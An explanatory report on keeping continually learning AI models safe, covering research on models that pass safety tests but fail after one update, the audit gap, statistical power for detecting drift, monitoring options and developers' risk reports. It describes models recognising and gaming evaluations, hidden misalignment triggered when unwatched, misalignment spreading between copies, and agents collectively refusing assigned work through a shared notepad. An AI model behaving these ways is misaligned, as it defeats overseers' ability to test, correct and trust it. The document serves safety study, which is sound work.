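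If written memory could do everything that weight updates do, developers could avoid many of the problems with shared weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could make a model function as if it were learning on the job. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a method in which a second model studies examples and their rewards, then rewrites the first model's instructions. People can read the resulting lessons, but the method doesn't perform as well as reinforcement learning that changes the weights.

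Steven Byrnes thinks the gap is fundamental for research that invents new fields. In a discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines training a language model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

The reason is that the ideas build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication. For each new token, a language model has a fixed number of layers in which to work through such a chain of ideas, and its early layers can't directly use what later layers computed for previous tokens. The model can write notes, but it reads them with the same weights it had when it couldn't understand the textbook. A human student's brain changes over the weeks they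 spend studying the subject.

Others in the discussion reply that writing removes the limit on the number of steps, because a model that has worked out what a matrix is can write an explanation suited to its own early layers and build on that. Reinforcement learning could improve these explanations. Byrnes answers that good textbooks already contain clear explanations, so a model's own notes would be no easier for it to understand. Byrnes also says nobody has run the experiment. Solving hard problems with concepts from the training data wouldn't settle the matter, because the prediction is about concepts that are new to the model.

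Even if Byrnes is right, many jobs may not require this kind of learning. One participant in the discussion suggests that automating AI research might not require it either, because the field already has well-developed concepts and many accessible improvements left to find. Written memory could then be enough for most deployed systems, and developers could reserve weight updates for research that needs new concepts.

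*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests a way to combine the two. One copy of the model would learn through its weights and write general instructions from what it learned. The version that the developer tested before release would then do the work with those instructions in its context. Limiting how far the instructions could depart from what the tested version would have written would restrict the changed copy's influence. The idea is untested, and it would fail in the cases Byrnes worries about, where the tested version couldn't understand the instructions without changing its own weights.

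## Testing whether safety survived an update

Someone still has to check that an updated model behaves safely, whether the developer uses replay, a protected subspace or a removable module. Tests done before release can't settle this, because the updated model has different weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the evaluation of a continually learning model has a half-life, since every interaction may move the model further from the version that evaluators tested.

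If test conversations end up in the training data, the model may learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe. It could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and answer them more cautiously than everyday requests. A developer can keep its own tests out of the training data, but an outside evaluator's questions are harder to exclude because they arrive mixed in with those of ordinary users.

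To show that an update did no damage, a developer would have to put the same questions to the old and new versions of the model, find no loss in any behaviour it cares about, and work out how large a loss the test could have missed. This would be good evidence about that update but much weaker evidence about the next one, because two models can give identical answers and still respond very differently to the same training.

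### Passing every test until the next update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved this in a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a request x and a response y, such as a request for a bomb design and a working design. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if

$$f_\theta(x) \ne y \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in O$$

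A model has post-update alignment relative to a training dataset V if the same condition still holds after one gradient step on V, whatever the size of the step. Surviving one step is a minimal requirement, because a model that fails it can't be relied on through hundreds of updates.

The theorem holds for any choice of O and V, under mild conditions. Static alignment doesn't guarantee post-update alignment. A black-box test, which uses only the model's answers, can't establish post-update alignment either, even with unlimited questions.

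Two models can give identical answers and still change differently under the same update, because a model's answers don't determine its weights. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. It returns the input unchanged whether a = b = 1 or a = 10 and b = 0.1, so testing its answers can't distinguish the two versions. But a small gradient step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second. The same training example therefore moves the second version's output about 50 times as far. Large networks have far more of this redundancy, and Bakman and colleagues prove that it can conceal an arbitrarily large number of forbidden responses.

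To see whether this could happen in language models, they deliberately made fragile versions of two open models. They then gave the originals and the fragile versions one gradient step on 32 ordinary Alpaca instructions:

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, before | After | Trivia accuracy, before | After | Private facts revealed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 58.8% | 58.2% | 0% | 0% |
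| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 54.9% | 6.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 63.5% | 67.2% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 61.4% | 12.6% | 0% | 100% |

The trivia test measured honesty, since a model that deliberately gives false answers scores badly. The private facts were about fictional people the models were supposed to have forgotten. Before the step, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the original on these harmful requests.

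The failures depended on the training data. A step on a different collection of general instructions triggered most of them, but a step on school mathematics triggered very few. After the mathematics step, the fragile Llama model still responded safely to 92.3% of the harmful requests.

Bakman and colleagues also report that larger models can conceal more, but their experiment used a single 3-billion-weight Llama model and varied the rank of its LoRA module from 2 to 16. As the rank increased, so did the number of random sequences the model could hide until the update, roughly in proportion. This supports the theorem's prediction about trainable weights, but it doesn't show that a 300-billion-weight model can hide more than a 3-billion-weight one.

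Bakman and colleagues prove that such models can exist but don't claim that ordinary training produces them. Their unmodified models barely changed after one step. Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse quickly after harmless training, but this still took 25 steps on all the weights. The experiments also don't fully match the theorem, because the fragile language models didn't match the originals on every possible question. A broad enough test might therefore have exposed them before the update.

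### The gap between safe outputs and internal robustness

A model's answers may not show how robust it is, so an evaluator can disturb the model slightly and see how easily it stops refusing. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that observation can certify and the vulnerability that only such an intervention reveals.

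Another study also built fragile versions of three open models, each with 2 to 3 billion weights. The fragile versions refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals. A classifier that read the models' activations gave both versions almost the same scores, so this simple internal check didn't reveal the fragility either. But after a small, targeted change to those activations, the fragile models complied with 54% to 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 3% to 48% for the originals. Random changes of the same size led to compliance with at most 12% of prompts. Harmful fine-tuning brought the fragile models to 80% compliance within 5 steps, while the originals took 10 to 25.

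The 48% came from an ordinary safety-trained Qwen model, so fragility is a matter of degree. Jiang and colleagues also tested four released safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no large gap between targeted and random pushes in any of them. The clearest sign of a gap was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful prompts after a targeted push and 8 of 60 after a random one. Four models are too few to show how common the problem is, and the researchers present their work only as proof that the problem exists.

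The number of training steps a model can withstand could still be a useful measurement. If it fell from 20 to 8 over a month while the model's refusal rate stayed at 100%, the developer would have a warning that they couldn't get from the model's answers alone. Measuring it requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators often don't have.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Even a simple before-and-after comparison can fail for lack of data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a study in which misaligned answers rise from 0.4% to 0.9%.

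Of 1,000 answers from each version, 4 are misaligned before the update and 9 after it. If the update had changed nothing, each of these 13 answers would be equally likely to come from either version, like a coin toss. Thirteen tosses split 9 to 4 or more unevenly about 27% of the time, so the rise could easily be chance.

With 10,000 answers from each version, the counts are 40 and 90. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two rates varies by chance, is

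$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of answers from each version. It is 0.36 percentage points for 1,000 answers and 0.11 for 10,000. The rise of 0.5 points is therefore 1.4 standard errors in the smaller study and 4.4 in the larger one. Chance alone produces a difference of more than about 2 standard errors only 5% of the time, so the larger study has almost certainly found a real change.

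Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise. With 1,000, the chance is below 30%. Studies often need more, because answers to different wordings of one question tend to be similar. In Kaplan's data, this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the requirement to up to about 12,000. Asking the same few questions more times doesn't solve the problem. The original study of emergent misalignment asked eight main questions many times, and Kaplan argues that it therefore had only eight independent measurements.

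### Measuring drift against a known error

Kaplan's instrument tests for "disposition drift", a change in a model's stable tendencies. It has 30 questions about whether the model would turn down resources or influence beyond what its task needs, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The instrument also includes 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model classifies the answers.

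Kaplan applied it to Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. Each version of each model answered every question twice, so any difference between the two sets of answers had to be noise. On the self-interest questions, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected with a 5% error rate. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

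The smallest change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, in percentage points, depended on the model and the behaviour:

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

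To check that the instrument could detect real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows the change in aligned answers to the self-interest questions, in percentage points, relative to a copy trained only on correct advice:

| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
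| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The 75% result is the most worrying. With reasoning off, the model gave aligned answers 30 points less often. With reasoning on, the test put any change in the same weights at no more than about 3 points in either direction, which by itself would look like strong evidence that the harmful answers had no effect. In another experiment, a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. A test result therefore applies only to the settings used in the test, and developers and customers often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money.

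The choice of comparison can also hide damage. Kaplan compared most models with the copy trained on correct advice, to isolate the effect of harmful content. But training on correct advice had itself cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off. A developer checking whether safety survived an update should therefore compare the new model with the one from before the update.

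In these experiments, Kaplan deliberately caused drift in two small models with a single round of training. The questions also look like test questions. Answers to the ones that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others, but a more capable model could still behave differently when tested.

### Testing a model that changes every few hours

At Cursor's five-hour interval, a model would go through about 1,750 versions a year. A developer could test every version's answers, run trial updates on copies, or monitor the model's internals:

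| Approach | What it can reveal | Work for each version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing answers | Losses that have already happened | About 1,600 answers, using Kaplan's questions twice with reasoning on and off | Can't show what the next update will do |
| Trial updates | How easily further training would weaken safety | Several extra training runs, each followed by a test | Real updates may use different data |
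| Monitoring internals | Changes that answers don't yet show | One pass through a fixed set of prompts | A change may be harmless |

Testing 1,600 answers is affordable, since Cursor already collects billions of tokens in each cycle. But evaluations in which experts spend days or weeks probing for dangerous abilities are too expensive to repeat every cycle.

Frequent testing creates statistical problems. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer who tests every version will get one about every four days. Slow drift could also go unnoticed if the developer compares each version only with the previous one. If each update makes the model 0.1 points less safe, a test that detects changes of 3 points will probably miss every step, yet the model will have lost 3 points in just over six days. Comparing each version with the last thoroughly tested one avoids this problem.

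Trial updates are the most direct way to predict how future updates will affect a model's safety, but training copies on three kinds of data takes three extra training runs and four tests instead of one. The results can also be falsely reassuring, as they were when the fragile Llama model was trained on mathematics data. Trial updates make more sense before a major release or before a developer lets a model learn from a new kind of data.

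The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees more promise in monitoring the model's internals. If researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, a program could check those features after every batch of updates and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. The group acknowledges that the tools for tracking features through learning don't exist yet.

Early results are mixed. In Kaplan's experiments, an internal reading of power-seeking at the 75% dose had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful model, even though the answers looked normal with reasoning on. But earlier training on correct advice had moved that reading about twice as far as the harmful content did, without making the answers to the self-interest questions less aligned. A developer who treated every large movement as a danger sign would therefore reject many harmless updates. Tests can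 also miss harmful changes. The activation classifier in Jiang and colleagues' study failed to detect the fragile models, and the overlap score described earlier failed to single out some damaging data.

A sensible compromise would be to run a small set of questions and internal checks on every version, and to repeat the thorough evaluation only when the model has changed too much since the last version that received one. The Oxford group suggests setting limits on such change that automatically trigger re-evaluation. Nobody yet has a reliable way to set these limits, because a small change in the weights can do a lot of damage while a large one may do none.

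### What developers report about changes during deployment

Leading developers publish risk assessments of their models based mainly on tests done before release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that these assessments leave out the important possibility that a model adopts a dangerous goal only in rare situations the tests didn't include, and that the goal then spreads between copies in the ways described earlier. A mild version of this happened when xAI's chatbot Grok went through a period of calling itself MechaHitler on the social network X.

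Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos discussed this kind of spread for a particular model. The documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Muse Spark did not. Anthropic was reassured mainly because Mythos was not good enough at long-term, stealthy planning to spread a goal unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agreed but expects that reason to stop holding soon.

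Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and its April report on Claude Mythos Preview each had a section on what limits the spread of "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment of this kind is low, but acknowledged that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, in which case more testing would provide little reassurance.

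The August report also describes behaviour spreading through written memory. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic had set several agents to look for training data that could cause misalignment and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in the agents' shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring. The others then refused the task too, and a human supervisor noticed only after three days, when progress was slower than expected. The objection may have been reasonable, but Anthropic called the episode concerning because more harmful behaviour could spread in the same way. Testing each agent alone, without the notepad, could have missed the change.

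Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The change was due to a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not to learning after release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the November system card for Mythos 5.2 treats alignment risk as an update to the previous assessment and keeps the rating at "low".

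Outside scrutiny has been limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

The August report covers events up to 15 July, about a month before it came out. That delay matters little for a model with frozen weights, but a model updated every five hours would have gone through more than 140 new versions in that time.
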